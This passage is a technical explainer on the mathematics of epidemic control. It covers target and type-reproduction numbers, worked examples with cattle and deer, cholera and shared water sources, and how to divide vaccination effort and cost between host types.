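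*The minimum effort required to eradicate infections in models with backward bifurcation* (Safan, Heesterbeek and Dietz, 2006) studies a model in which recovered people are r times as easy to infect as people who have never had the disease. Backward bifurcation occurs if r is greater than 1 + μ/α, where μ is the death rate and α is the recovery rate. For a short illness in a long-lived host, μ/α is tiny, so a slight increase in susceptibility after recovery is enough to cause it.

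R0 is calculated for a population that has never met the disease. If r is 2 and most people have already had it, each case causes nearly twice as many infections as R0 suggests. Solving the model for its steady states, with births balancing deaths, shows that the infection can persist as long as R0 is at least

(√α + √((r - 1) × μ))² / (r × (α + μ)).

When r is 2 and the illness lasts a thousandth of a lifetime, an established infection dies out only if control brings R0 below 0.53. If R0 is 1.5 without control, blocking just over 33 per cent of transmission keeps the infection from invading a population that has never had it, but clearing it from a population where it is established takes about 65 per cent.

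The programme could relax to the lower figure only once people who had never had the disease made up most of the population, because those who have had it remain easier to infect.

Public health measures can cause this behaviour. Hadeler and van den Driessche (1997), in *Backward Bifurcation in Epidemic Control*, found it in models that included such measures. They concluded that the effort needed for elimination depends on the turning point where the persistent state disappears, rather than on the reproduction number. *Backward bifurcation and hysteresis in models of recurrent tuberculosis* describes the same behaviour in tuberculosis, which people can develop more than once.

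### Repeated introductions

When T is below 1, every chain of infection ends, but new chains can still start. With 30 per cent of the cattle vaccinated, T1 is 0.91, and one infected cow brought into the district leads on average to 1/(1 - 0.91), or about 11, infected cattle, including itself. If traders bring in two infected cows a month, the district will have about 22 infected cattle a month for as long as the trade continues. With 50 per cent vaccinated, T1 is 0.65 and the figure is about 6 a month. Where introductions are common, it is therefore worth paying for coverage well above the threshold.

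The source may be a reservoir that receives no infection back. Greenman and Hoyle give the example of Machupo virus, which spread in Bolivia in 1962. Rodents infected people, but people infected few or no rodents. T for people counts only the infections that descend from a person, and those chains never pass through rodents, so T is finite even though the rodents can sustain the virus alone. When a reservoir can sustain infection alone, T has no finite value only if K is irreducible, so that infection can return to the reservoir. People continued to catch the virus from rodents, and the epidemic ended after domestic cats were imported to prey on the rodents. *Modeling spillover dynamics* notes that a natural reservoir must have a reproduction number above 1. It can therefore go on infecting people however well a programme controls transmission between them.

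### Chance

K contains averages, but chance strongly affects small outbreaks. *Inferring R0 in emerging epidemics* explains that an infection may disappear quickly even when R0 is above 1. In the running example without vaccination, T1 is 1.3. If the number of animals each case infects varies randomly around its average (following a Poisson distribution), an outbreak starting with one infected cow has a 77 per cent chance of dying out by itself. With ten infected cows at the start, the chance is 7 per cent.

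About three out of four single introductions would thus die out even in a district with no programme, so a veterinary service that sees one or two die out after it starts vaccinating has learned very little about whether T1 is below 1.

### Generations and days

When k22 is 0.9, T1 is 5.3, but the average chain from one cow to the next takes ten generations because it usually passes through many deer. R0 is 1.42, so cases double about every two generations. For an infection that spreads only among cattle with a T of 2, cases double every generation. If a generation lasts ten days in both cases, the first infection takes about 20 days to double and the second takes 10. The first still requires more control, 81 per cent compared with 50 per cent.

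Converting growth per generation into growth per day also requires knowing when infected hosts pass on the infection. In the simplest case, every new infection begins exactly d days after the one that caused it, and cases multiply by the d-th root of R0 each day. With an R0 of 1.42 and a gap of ten days, cases grow by 3.6 per cent a day.

The same applies to the decline under a successful programme. Vaccinating 25 per cent of the cattle in the original example lowers T1 to 0.975 and R0 to 0.988. Cases then take about 56 generations to halve, or a year and a half if each generation lasts ten days. With 50 per cent vaccinated, they halve in about five weeks.

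## The target reproduction number

Vaccinating cattle protects them from infected deer and from one another, so it changes a whole row of K. Many measures change only part of a row. A fence between the pasture and the forest reduces infection between cattle and deer but not among cattle, while a ban on moving cattle between farms reduces infection among cattle but not between the two species. The type-reproduction number assumes that a programme reduces every entry in a row or column by the same fraction, so it cannot give the required fraction for the fence or the ban. The target reproduction number gives the required fraction for any chosen set of entries.

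Shuai and colleagues give several practical examples. Nipah virus infects bats, pigs and people, and better conditions on pig farms would reduce transmission among pigs without changing how often people meet bats. In a cholera outbreak, parents can keep children away from contaminated water, but the children may still infect one another. If two groups of people share a river and only one of them gets clean water, only the entry for infections that this group catches from the river changes. Limiting travel to and from one of three regions changes four entries, one for each direction of spread between that region and each of the other two, but doesn't change transmission within any region.

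### The definition and its correction

The target set S is the list of entries that a programme acts on. Let K_S be the matrix K with every other entry set to zero. Then K - K_S is the untargeted remainder, and if its spectral radius is below 1, the target reproduction number is

T_S = ρ(K_S (I - K + K_S)⁻¹),

where ρ stands for the spectral radius. As in the formula for T1, the inverse adds up all the chains of infection that use only untargeted routes. Multiplying by K_S adds one more infection at the end, along a targeted route, so the product counts the targeted infections that descend from one case with no other targeted infection in between. The required fraction is again 1 - 1/T_S, but now it is a fraction of the transmission along the targeted routes, and not necessarily of the hosts.

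Shuai and colleagues published this definition in a 2015 erratum, after James Watmough and John Moon asked about the original. The 2013 formula kept every entry that had a target somewhere in its row and a target somewhere in its column. This makes no difference if all the targets are in one row or one column, or if the programme targets whole rows or whole columns, but it does for other target sets. Suppose a programme spaces out the feeding places of both species, which reduces transmission from cattle to cattle and from deer to deer. Both rows and both columns contain a target, so the 2013 formula keeps all four entries and gives R0, which is 1.145. The corrected formula gives 1.47. The required fraction is therefore 31.9 per cent, not 12.6 per cent, and a programme that stopped at 12.6 per cent would leave a growth factor of 1.09.

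The worked examples in the 2013 paper are mostly still correct, because they were calculated with the right matrix. But the explicit formula for this case has a misprint, a coefficient of 1 that should be 4. A planner who uses the original formula without reading the erratum will get a required fraction of 15 per cent, which is less than half of what is needed.

### One route at a time

When a programme targets a single entry, the symbol T carries two subscripts, for the type that catches the infection and the type that passes it on. T12 is the number for infections that cattle catch from deer. With two host types, the formulas are

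T12 = T21 = k12 × k21 / ((1 - k11) × (1 - k22)),

T11 = k11 × (1 - k22) / (1 - k22 - k12 × k21),

and T22 is the same as T11 with the two types exchanged.

To see where T12 comes from, take a cow that has just caught the infection from a deer. It starts a cluster of infected cattle that contains 1/(1 - 0.5) = 2 animals on average, including itself. These two infect 1.2 deer, and each of those deer starts a cluster of 1.667 deer, which makes 2 infected deer in all. They infect 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 cattle. One infection from deer to cattle therefore leads to 1.6 more, so T12 is 1.6. The veterinary service has to block 1 - 1/1.6, or 37.5 per cent, of these infections, which lowers k12 from 0.8 to 0.5.

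T21 is the same because the infection must pass from cattle to deer exactly once for every time it returns. A barrier that works in only one direction, whichever it is, needs to block 37.5 per cent of transmission. A fence that reduces transmission in both directions by the same fraction acts twice on each round trip, so its T is √1.6, or 1.265, and it needs to block only 20.9 per cent.

Banning the movement of cattle between farms would reduce transmission among cattle. A cow infected by another cow infects 0.5 cattle directly and leads to another 0.8 through clusters of deer (0.6 × 1.667 × 0.8). Those 0.8 cattle lead to 0.64 more through deer, then 0.512, and so on. Including the first cow, that makes 1/(1 - 0.8) = 5 cattle, all but the first infected by deer. Each of the five infects 0.5 cattle directly, so T11 is 2.5. To stop the spread, the ban would have to prevent 60 per cent of infections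 between cattle, lowering k11 from 0.5 to 0.2.

Transmission among deer is a worse target. One infected deer leads through clusters of cattle to 0.8 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.96 other deer, so the corresponding family contains 1/(1 - 0.96) = 25 deer. Each infects 0.4 deer directly, so T22 is 25 × 0.4 = 10 and the required fraction is 90 per cent. The untargeted routes are almost enough to sustain the infection on their own, with a spectral radius of 0.987.

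Shuai and colleagues describe the same sums in terms of walks on the diagram of points and arrows. A closed walk follows the arrows back to its starting point, and its weight is the product of the entries along the way. T12 is the total weight of all closed walks from cattle that use the arrow from deer to cattle exactly once, as the last step.

| Targeted route | Three of the shortest closed walks | Sum over all walks |
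|---|---|---|
| Deer to cattle (T12) | cow, deer, cow: 0.48; cow, cow, deer, cow: 0.24; cow, deer, deer, cow: 0.192 | 1.6 |
| Cattle to cattle (T11) | cow, cow: 0.5; cow, deer, cow, cow: 0.24; cow, deer, deer, cow, cow: 0.096 | 2.5 |
| Deer to deer (T22) | deer, deer: 0.4; deer, cow, deer, deer: 0.192; deer, cow, cow, deer, deer: 0.096 | 10 |

The three walks listed for T22 make up less than 7 per cent of the total. Almost all of the total comes from long chains that no field team could trace, so the only realistic way to calculate T22 is from estimates of the four entries of K.

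There are infinitely many walks, but a short calculation can replace them. *Walks and cycles on a digraph with application to population dynamics* (Moon, Shuai and van den Driessche, 2014) derives new expressions for target reproduction numbers from closed walks and cycles. A cycle is a closed walk that visits no point twice before returning to its start. The running example has three cycles: cow to cow (weight 0.5), deer to deer (0.4), and the round trip between cow and deer (0.48). T11 is a ratio. Its denominator is 1 minus the weights of the cycles that avoid the targeted arrow, 1 - 0.4 - 0.48 = 0.12. Its numerator is the weight of the targeted cycle, minus the product of that weight and the weight of any cycle that shares no point with it, 0.5 - 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. T11 is therefore 0.3 / 0.12 = 2.5. With more host types, the calculation also includes products of the weights of three or more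 separate cycles, with alternating signs. *Target Reproduction Numbers and Applications to Biological Models* (van den Driessche, 2022) gives the general rule.

Shuai and colleagues point out that the target reproduction number is also a type-reproduction number if hosts are divided more finely. If cattle infected by cattle are one type and cattle infected by deer are another, T11 is the type-reproduction number of the first type. The matrix is larger but describes the same outbreak, so the reasoning that led to T1 still applies.

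### Part of an entry

Sometimes a measure acts on only part of one entry. Suppose that, of the 0.5 cattle that one cow infects, 0.4 are in its own herd and 0.1 are at markets, and the service can improve housing on farms but has no control over markets. Lewis, Shuai and van den Driessche (2019), in *A general theory for target reproduction numbers*, extended the definition to cover this. They write K = B + C, where B contains the transmission that the programme acts on and C contains everything else, and they allow the two to share an entry. Then

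T = ρ(B (I - C)⁻¹), provided that ρ(C) is below 1.

If B contains only the 0.4, and C contains the remaining 0.1 and the other three entries of K, then T is 0.4 × 0.6 / (0.9 × 0.6 - 0.48) = 4, so the service has to prevent 75 per cent of infections within herds. This leaves 0.1 within herds and 0.1 at markets, the same total of 0.2 as before. If 0.3 or less of the 0.5 had come from within herds, even perfect housing would have left k11 at 0.2 or more, and the programme could not have brought growth below 1.

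### Why dividing by T works

The main theorem, which has a three-line proof, is that if K is irreducible and ρ(C) < 1, dividing the targeted part B by T brings the spectral radius to exactly 1.

1. Let M = B(I - C)⁻¹. Since ρ(C) is below 1, the inverse is the sum I + C + C² + ..., so M has no negative entries. By a standard theorem of Perron and Frobenius, there is a row vector x, with no negative entries and not all zeros, such that xM = Tx.
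2. Multiply both sides on the right by (I - C). This gives xB = Tx - TxC.
3. Divide by T and rearrange to get x(C + B/T) = x.

The matrix under the programme is C + B/T, so 1 is one of its eigenvalues. Dividing by T keeps positive entries positive, so this matrix is irreducible if K is. For an irreducible nonnegative matrix, only the largest eigenvalue has a nonnegative eigenvector. The vector x is a nonnegative eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, so the spectral radius is 1.

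The entries of x can be read as scores for infected animals. When the programme targets transmission among cattle, x is (1, 1.333), so each infected cow scores 1 point and each infected deer scores 1.333. With k11 reduced to 0.2, a cow infects 0.2 cattle and 0.6 deer, which together score 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 point. A deer infects 0.8 cattle and 0.4 deer, which together score 0.8 + 0.533 = 1.333 points. Every case causes new cases with the same total score as its own, so the total never changes, and the infection can neither grow nor die away in the long run.

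Like T1, T is always on the same side of 1 as R0, because raising any entry of an irreducible matrix raises its spectral radius.

### Targeting more routes

Adding host types to a programme lowers T when R0 is above 1. The ordering theorem extends this to single entries, so a programme that acts on more routes never has to block a larger fraction of each. If cutting the entries in S by a fraction v brings growth to exactly 1, cutting additional entries by v brings it below 1, so a smaller v is enough for the larger set.

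| Routes targeted | Possible measure | T | Required fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | Equal protection of both species | 1.145 | 12.6% |
| Cattle to deer and deer to cattle | A fence | 1.265 | 20.9% |
| Both routes into cattle | A cattle vaccine | 1.3 | 23.1% |
| Both routes into deer | A deer vaccine | 1.36 | 26.5% |
| Cattle to cattle and deer to deer | Spacing out feeding places | 1.47 | 31.9% |
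| Deer to cattle | A one-way barrier | 1.6 | 37.5% |
| Cattle to cattle | A ban on moving cattle | 2.5 | 60% |
| Deer to deer | Thinning out deer herds | 10 | 90% |

The cattle vaccine acts on the routes of both the one-way barrier and the movement ban. Its required fraction is 23.1 per cent, compared with 37.5 per cent for the barrier and 60 per cent for the ban. A programme that covers all four routes has a required fraction of 12.6 per cent.

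The theorem ranks two programmes only when one contains the other. The one-way barrier and the movement ban have no route in common, so their order depends on how much transmission each route carries. In a district where one cow infected 0.9 cattle, one deer infected 0.1 deer, and the round trip between the species had a weight of 0.2, T11 would be 1.16 and T12 would be 2.22. The ban would then have to prevent 14 per cent of the infections it targets, and the barrier 55 per cent.

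How much each programme costs is a separate question, which Lewis and colleagues also treat.

### Clean water or sanitation for one village

T12 and T21 are always equal with two host types, but they can differ a lot with three or more. For example, suppose two villages share a river, and contaminated water counts as a third host type that people infect and that infects people. The unit used to measure contamination does not matter, because it cancels whenever a chain of infection enters the river and leaves again. All the numbers in this example are invented.

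| | Caused by one case in village 1 | Caused by one case in village 2 | Caused by one unit of contaminated water |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases in village 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| New cases in village 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New contaminated water | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

People from village 1 infect people in village 2 directly, but not the other way round, perhaps because visitors go in only one direction.

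A charity can give village 1 either clean water, which reduces the matrix entry for infections from the river to village 1, or latrines, which reduce the entry for contamination from village 1 to the river. The formulas of Shuai and colleagues for this kind of model give target reproduction numbers of 1.8 for clean water and 5 for latrines. To stop the spread, clean water must therefore prevent 44 per cent of the infections that village 1 catches from the river, whereas latrines must prevent 80 per cent of the contamination that village 1 causes.

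The difference comes from a chain that runs in only one direction. A person in village 1 infects someone in village 2, who contaminates the river, which infects someone in village 1. Clean water for village 1 breaks this chain, but latrines in village 1 do not, because the contamination comes from village 2. Shuai and colleagues prove that reversing the targeted routes does not change T if every cycle has the same weight in both directions. Here, the chain has a weight of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1 in one direction and zero in the other.

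If the charity serves both villages, the two measures become equivalent again. Clean water for everyone reduces the whole third column, latrines for everyone reduce the whole third row, and a type's row and column always have the same T. Here T is 1.4, so either measure needs to block 29 per cent.

### Cholera

Cholera bacteria spread through contaminated water and also directly from person to person. van den Driessche works with a model by Tien and Earn in which infected people shed bacteria into the water and the bacteria do not multiply there. Let D be the number of people that one infected person infects directly, and W the number infected through the water. Treating people as type 1 and water as type 2, k11 is D, k12 × k21 is W, and k22 is zero. The control measures then act on different entries:

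* A vaccine reduces both routes into people, so it has a T of D + W.
* Clean water reduces the route from water to people, and sanitation (the safe disposal of faeces) reduces the route from people to water. Both have a T of W/(1 - D), and they can work only if D is below 1.
* Isolating patients reduces direct transmission, with a T of D/(1 - W), and can work only if W is below 1. The model assumes that isolated patients still contaminate the water.

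The table compares an invented mild outbreak with estimates from the 2006 outbreak in Angola, which van den Driessche takes from Eisenberg, Robertson and Tien.

| Measure on its own | Invented outbreak (D = 0.6, W = 0.7) | Angola 2006 (D = 1.05, W = 4.84) |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | T = 1.3, block 23% | T = 5.89, block 83% |
| Clean water, or sanitation | T = 1.75, block 43% | Cannot work |
| Isolation | T = 2, block 50% | Cannot work |

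In Angola, water accounted for more than four-fifths of transmission, but clean water for everyone would not have ended the outbreak because the reproduction number for direct transmission alone, D, was an estimated 1.05, just above the threshold of 1. If D were 0.95, clean water could in theory have ended the outbreak, but only by preventing 99 per cent of infections from water.

Vaccination is the only measure in the table that could have worked alone, and it would have needed a very good vaccine. In 2017, van den Driessche put the effectiveness of cholera vaccines at 50 to 60 per cent, lasting only a short time. Vaccinating everyone in the country with a vaccine that prevents 60 per cent of infections would have lowered the reproduction number from 5.89 to 2.4. She suggests combining clean water, sanitation and better hygiene.

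The ranking also depends on whether bacteria grow in the water. Shuai and colleagues analyse a model in which they do, so k22 is positive. If k22 were 0.3 in the invented outbreak, vaccination would have to block 37.5 per cent instead of 23, and clean water 60 per cent instead of 43. Isolation could no longer end the outbreak, because transmission through the water would be enough to keep the infection exactly at replacement, even with no direct transmission. Treating the water to slow the bacteria's growth would become a new option.

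### Two values of R0 for one outbreak

Cholera raises the same kind of ambiguity as the square root in R0 for mosquito-borne infections. A modeller can treat the contamination of water as a new infection, as in the matrix above, or as a stage in transmission from one person to the next. In the Angolan example, R0 is 2.79 if contamination counts as a new infection and 5.89 if it does not. Both are correct thresholds, but vaccinating 64 per cent of people (1 - 1/2.79) with a perfect vaccine would still leave each case causing 2.1 others. That coverage would be enough only if the programme also reduced the contamination of water by 64 per cent.

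Lewis and colleagues explain such disagreements. Two modellers can divide the same process differently into new infections and other transitions. If modeller A counts as infections all the events that modeller B does, plus others, then B's R0 is a target reproduction number for A's matrix. The 5.89 is the T for vaccination, calculated from the matrix whose R0 is 2.79. By the ordering theorem, B's R0 is larger than A's whenever the infection can spread.

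De Reggi, Scarabel and Vermiglio (2023), in *Approximating reproduction numbers*, note that this freedom to choose has led to many criticisms and misconceptions about R0. In their method, the user makes the choice explicit by dividing all transmission into a part to count and a remainder. Depending on the division, the same calculation gives R0, a type-reproduction number, or a number for a stage of illness such as the asymptomatic phase. The method deals with infections whose spread depends on age, so host types form a continuum instead of a finite list. Wang, in *Target reproduction numbers for reaction-diffusion population models*, extends target reproduction numbers to populations that move through space.

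### The same number in ecology

In terms of B and C, R0 is the case in which the programme targets everything, so that C is zero and T is ρ(K). The type-reproduction number is the case in which B is a complete row or column. Ecologists have long used a third case. They describe a population with a projection matrix, P, which gives the numbers in each stage of life next year from the numbers this year. Its spectral radius is the population's growth rate. P is the sum of a matrix F for births and a matrix U for survival and growth from one stage to the next. The net reproductive value, which is the average number of offspring that an individual has in its lifetime, is

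ρ(F (I - U)⁻¹).

This is the target reproduction number for a change that affects only births, with B = F and C = U. The inverse gives the years an individual can expect to spend in each stage, and F gives the births in those years.

Van den Driessche calculates a growth rate of 1.03 and a net reproductive value of 2.01 for the resident killer whales of British Columbia, from data for 1973 to 1987. The population would have stopped growing if every rate of birth, survival and maturing had fallen by 3 per cent, or if births alone had fallen by 50 per cent. The two percentages differ so much because killer whales live for a long time, and a small change in survival adds up over many years.

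Conservationists, unlike epidemiologists, usually want to raise a reproduction number above 1. The theorem still applies, because dividing the targeted entries by a T below 1 makes them larger. Suppose the eggs one adult salmon lays in a year lead to 0.64 new adults, and an adult has a 20 per cent chance of surviving to the next year. The net reproductive value is 0.64/(1 - 0.2) = 0.8, so the population is shrinking. Raising either the number of eggs per adult or the share of eggs that hatch by 25 per cent would stop the decline, because every salmon passes through each of these steps once. A limit on fishing raises adult survival instead. If juveniles either mature or die within a year, the formula for that single entry gives T = 0.2/(1 - 0.64) = 0.56, so the survival rate would have to rise from 20 to 36 per cent.

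## Combining controls, and what they cost

A programme often has more than one measure available and a limited budget. Combining measures lowers the fraction each must achieve, by an amount that depends on whether they act on the same chains of infection. The cheapest programme may still put all its effort into one host type.

### One measure with two effects

Suppose a feed supplement makes every cow a fraction v harder to infect, and makes any cow that does catch the infection a fraction w less contagious. Each effect acts once on every chain of infection from one cow to the next, so the type-reproduction number T1 falls from 1.3 to (1 - v) × (1 - w) × 1.3. Spread stops when

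(1 - v) × (1 - w) × T1 < 1.

If the two effects are equally strong, each has to exceed 12.3 per cent, compared with 23.1 per cent for a supplement with only one of them. The two reductions add up to 24.6 per cent, slightly more than the single reduction, because the second acts only on what remains after the first. The supplement therefore saves money only if it provides both effects for less than they would cost separately.

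Some measures act on the contact and not on the animal, and they need a different calculation. Suppose all infections to or from cattle happen at the troughs where cattle drink, and the service disinfects a fraction v of them. An infection that passes from cow to deer and back to a cow involves two trough visits, so the programme has two chances to block it. An infection that passes directly from cow to cow involves only one. The condition at the threshold is

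(1 - v) × k11 + (1 - v)² × k12 × k21 / (1 - k22) = 1,

or 0.5 × (1 - v) + 0.8 × (1 - v)² = 1 for the cattle and deer. Solving this quadratic equation gives 15.2 per cent. Heesterbeek and Roberts reached an equation of this form in their treatment of vector control. The answer also fits the ordering of target sets, because disinfection acts on three of the four entries of K. Its target reproduction number is 1.18, between 1.145 for all four entries and 1.265 for the fence, which acts on two.

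Vaccines need a third calculation if they reach only some of the animals. Many vaccines make an animal less likely to catch an infection and also less contagious if it does. Suppose a cattle vaccine halves both. A vaccinated cow then contributes a quarter as much transmission as an unvaccinated one, so the vaccine works like one that is 75 per cent effective, and the service must cover 23.1 / 0.75 = 30.8 per cent of the cattle. Treating the two effects as separate programmes and solving (1 - 0.5p)² × 1.3 = 1 gives a coverage p of 24.6 per cent, but T1 would still be 1.06 at that coverage. The equation wrongly assumes that unvaccinated cows, once infected, are as likely as vaccinated ones to be less contagious.

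### Sharing the effort between cattle and deer

If the service vaccinates a fraction p1 of the cattle and p2 of the deer, the first row of K shrinks by the factor 1 - p1 and the second by 1 - p2. Putting the reduced entries into the formula for T1 and setting the result equal to 1 gives

(1 - p1) × k11 + (1 - p1) × (1 - p2) × k12 × k21 / (1 - (1 - p2) × k22) = 1.

Solving for p1 gives the share of cattle that the service must vaccinate for any given coverage of deer:

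p1 = 1 - (1 - (1 - p2) × k22) / (k11 + (1 - p2) × (k12 × k21 - k11 × k22)).

With 10 per cent of the deer vaccinated, for example, p1 is 1 - 0.64/0.752, or 14.9 per cent.

| Deer vaccinated | Cattle vaccinated | Sum of the two percentages |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.1% | 23.1 |
| 5% | 19.1% | 24.1 |
| 10% | 14.9% | 24.9 |
| 15% | 10.6% | 25.6 |
| 20% | 6.1% | 26.1 |
| 26.5% | 0% | 26.5 |

The ends of the curve are the fractions required when only cattle or only deer are protected, and protecting 12.6 per cent of each is a point between them. The service can use the curve even before anyone has worked out prices. If farmers will accept vaccination for only 10 per cent of their cattle, the service can still stop the infection by vaccinating 15.6 per cent of the deer.

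### The cheapest point on the curve

Lewis and colleagues assume that cost is proportional to coverage. If vaccinating all of type 1 costs d1 and vaccinating all of type 2 costs d2, a programme that covers fractions p1 and p2 costs d1 × p1 + d2 × p2. Which programme is cheapest depends on how the curve bends.

One percentage point of deer coverage replaces 0.79 points of cattle coverage at the top of the table and 0.96 points at the bottom. Deer vaccination therefore becomes more valuable as the service does more of it, so if starting on the deer is worthwhile, switching to them entirely is better still. The cheapest plan must be to vaccinate only cattle or only deer. Cattle are the better target if a point of deer coverage costs more than 23.1 / 26.5 = 0.87 times as much as a point of cattle coverage, and deer are better if it costs less.

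In a district with 10,000 cattle and 2,000 deer, one percentage point of coverage is 100 cattle or 20 deer. The service should therefore vaccinate cattle unless vaccinating a deer costs less than 4.4 times as much as vaccinating a cow. Near this ratio, a wrong choice would add little to the cost. When the two ends of the curve cost the same, the worst mixture on it costs only 2.5 per cent more than either.

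Vaccinating only one kind of host costs less than vaccinating some of each, because in a mixed programme the two vaccines block some of the same transmission. In the mosquito-borne example, where R0 is 2, protecting 50 per cent of people and 50 per cent of mosquitoes stops the spread, as does protecting 75 per cent of people alone, but the mixed programme blocks a quarter of the round trips between people and mosquitoes twice. If covering all people costs the same as covering all mosquitoes, the mixed programme costs a third more.

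Transmission within a type can instead favour combining controls. However many cattle are vaccinated, deer can still infect other deer, so a little of each programme may be cheaper than a lot of one. For two types with R0 above 1 and both k11 and k22 below 1, Theorem 8 of Lewis and colleagues gives the condition that separates the two cases.

| Transmission | Cost ratio d2/d1 | Cheapest programme |
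|---|---|---|
| k12 × k21 above k11 × k22 | above r | type 1 only, 1 - 1/T1 |
| k12 × k21 above k11 × k22 | below r | type 2 only, 1 - 1/T2 |
| k11 × k22 above k12 × k21 | between r_low and r_high | some of both |
| k11 × k22 above k12 × k21 | above r_high | type 1 only, 1 - 1/T1 |
| k11 × k22 above k12 × k21 | below r_low | type 2 only, 1 - 1/T2 |

The three critical ratios are

r = (1 - 1/T1) / (1 - 1/T2),

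r_high = k12 × k21 / (k11 + k12 × k21 - k11 × k22)²,

r_low = (k22 + k12 × k21 - k11 × k22)² / (k12 × k21).

For the cattle and deer, k12 × k21 is 0.48 and k11 × k22 is 0.2, so the first two rows apply and r is 0.87. When the service should protect some of both, the best coverage of type 2 is

p2 = 1 - (k11 - √(k12 × k21 × d1/d2)) / (k11 × k22 - k12 × k21),

and the formula for p1 is the same with the two types exchanged.

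### How much the choice matters

The paper's first numerical example has two groups in which each case infects 0.5 others in its own group and 0.6 in the other. The type-reproduction number T is 0.5 + 0.36/0.5 = 1.22 for either group, so the programme should protect 18.0 per cent of whichever group is cheaper to cover.

The second example swaps the numbers, to 0.6 within each group and 0.5 between them. Transmission within groups is now greater than transmission between them, and it is best to protect some of both groups if d2/d1 is between 0.96 and 1.04. Lewis and colleagues report a T of about 1.11 for this example, but their formula gives 0.6 + 0.25/0.4 = 1.225. (The square root of 1.225 is 1.107, which may be how the error arose.) If only one group is protected, the correct required fraction is 18.4 per cent. A health service that relied on the printed value would protect 9.9 per cent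 of that group, and the infection would keep growing by about 5 per cent per generation. The limits of 0.96 and 1.04 are correct.

R0 is 1.1 in both examples, so stopping spread by protecting both groups equally means protecting 9.1 per cent of each. The table adds two invented cases with the same R0 and compares the total effort when both groups cost the same to protect.

| Infected within the group | Infected in the other group | One group alone | Both groups equally |
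|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 17.4% | 9.1% + 9.1% = 18.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 18.0% | 18.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 18.4% | 18.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 23.1% | 18.2% |

In the paper's own examples, the cheapest choice saves about 1 per cent of the cost. It saves much more when the groups are nearly separate, as in the last row, where protecting both is cheaper for any cost ratio between 0.42 and 2.37. Lewis and colleagues suggest infections that spread in several geographic regions as a practical case.

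The curve still applies when one type can sustain the infection alone, although the theorem does not. If each deer infects 1.2 others, as in the earlier example, vaccinating deer alone must reach 53.7 per cent of them to stop the spread. Vaccinating half the cattle lowers the requirement for deer to 34.2 per cent, and vaccinating all of them lowers it to 16.7 per cent. Adding cattle vaccination saves money if a percentage point of cattle coverage costs less than 0.41 times as much as a point of deer coverage. Below 0.33 times, the cheapest programme is to vaccinate all the cattle and 16.7 per cent of the deer.

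### More than two types

The quantity k11 × k22 - k12 × k21 is the determinant of K, which equals the product of its two eigenvalues. The larger eigenvalue is always positive, so the sign of the smaller one determines whether combining controls can cost less than using one alone. It is -0.245 for the cattle and deer, -0.1 in the paper's first example and 0.1 in the second.

Hill and Longini conjectured that a similar rule holds for any number of types. If no eigenvalue of K is negative, they expected the reproduction number under vaccination to be a convex function of coverage. The average of two programmes would then never have a higher reproduction number than the average of their two reproduction numbers, which favours spreading the vaccine. If only one eigenvalue is positive, they expected the function to be concave, so that averaging never gives a lower value, which favours concentrating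 the vaccine. *Effective reproduction number* (Delmas, Dronnier and Zitt, 2021) gives counterexamples to both parts with only three types. One of its matrices has eigenvalues of about 24.8, 2.9 and 1.3, all positive, yet the function curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others.

They also proved the conjecture when K is symmetrizable, meaning that multiplying each row by some positive number can make the table symmetric. Cairns had already proved the convex part. Every irreducible table for two types is symmetrizable, so Theorem 8 doesn't need this condition. A table for three types is not symmetrizable if the chain from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1 has a different weight from its reverse, as with the two villages whose visitors went in only one direction.

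In the concave case with costs proportional to coverage, at least one of the cheapest programmes partly protects at most one type and protects every other type completely or not at all. If a programme partly protects two types, the service can shift money from one to the other without changing the total cost. The reproduction number is a concave function of the amount shifted, so it does not rise in at least one of the two directions. The service can keep shifting money in that direction until one of the two types has full protection or none.

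A common rule of thumb is to vaccinate the hosts with the most contacts first, but it gives no guidance when all hosts have the same number. Delmas, Dronnier and Zitt (2021), in *Optimal vaccination*, use groups arranged in a ring to show how much the best strategy can then vary. Suppose there are 12 equal groups and each case infects two others, all in the next group around the ring. Stopping spread by protecting every group equally would take half the population, whereas protecting one group completely breaks the ring and takes only a twelfth. On this ring, equal protection is the worst way to use any amount of vaccine.

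Now suppose each case infects one person in each of the two neighbouring groups. R0 is still 2, but protecting all groups equally is neither the best nor the worst programme. With enough vaccine for a quarter of the population, spreading it evenly lowers the reproduction number to 1.5, while vaccinating every fourth group completely lowers it to 1.41. Delmas and colleagues find another allocation that lowers it further.

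The two-way ring also creates a problem for a programme that receives its vaccine in instalments. Vaccinating every third group leaves isolated pairs of groups and a reproduction number of exactly 1, while vaccinating every second group stops transmission. But a programme that has vaccinated every third group, four in all, cannot switch to every second group by adding two more, because some of the first four are in the wrong places. Delmas and colleagues found numerically that, on this ring, giving each new dose where it helps most does not produce the best allocation for every supply.

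Planning is easier when a best programme vaccinates some hosts of every type, because multiplying all the unvaccinated fractions by the same number then gives another best programme. Delmas and colleagues credit this scaling rule to Poghotanyan, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained minimization problems for the reproduction number in meta-population models*. In the second example of Lewis and colleagues, with equal costs, the best programme at the threshold, where the reproduction number is 1, leaves 90.9 per cent of each group unvaccinated. To reach a reproduction number of 0.8, a service would multiply both fractions by 0.8, leaving 72.7 per cent of each group unvaccinated.

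### Costs that rise with coverage

All these results assume proportional costs, which remains a common assumption. *Equivalence by coupling for heterogeneous SIS models* (2025), for instance, allows a general cost function but concentrates on costs that are linear in coverage. Real programmes usually reach the easy cases first, leaving cows on remote farms or with owners who refuse vaccination, and deer that avoid the bait. Lewis and colleagues accept that costs may rise near full coverage, and that targeting both people and mosquitoes may then be better, even though targeting only one is better under their theorem.

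How much this matters depends on how high the coverage must be. Suppose that protecting a fraction p of a type costs d × p / (1 - p). The first few per cent cost almost the same as before, but reaching 50 per cent costs d, 75 per cent costs 3d, and 90 per cent costs 9d. The cost grows without limit as coverage approaches 100 per cent.

| Example | Cheapest with proportional costs | Cheapest with rising costs |
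|---|---|---|
| Cattle and deer, d1 = d2 | 23.1% of cattle | 16.2% of cattle and 8.5% of deer |
| People and mosquitoes, R0 = 2, d1 = d2 | 75% of either | 50% of both |
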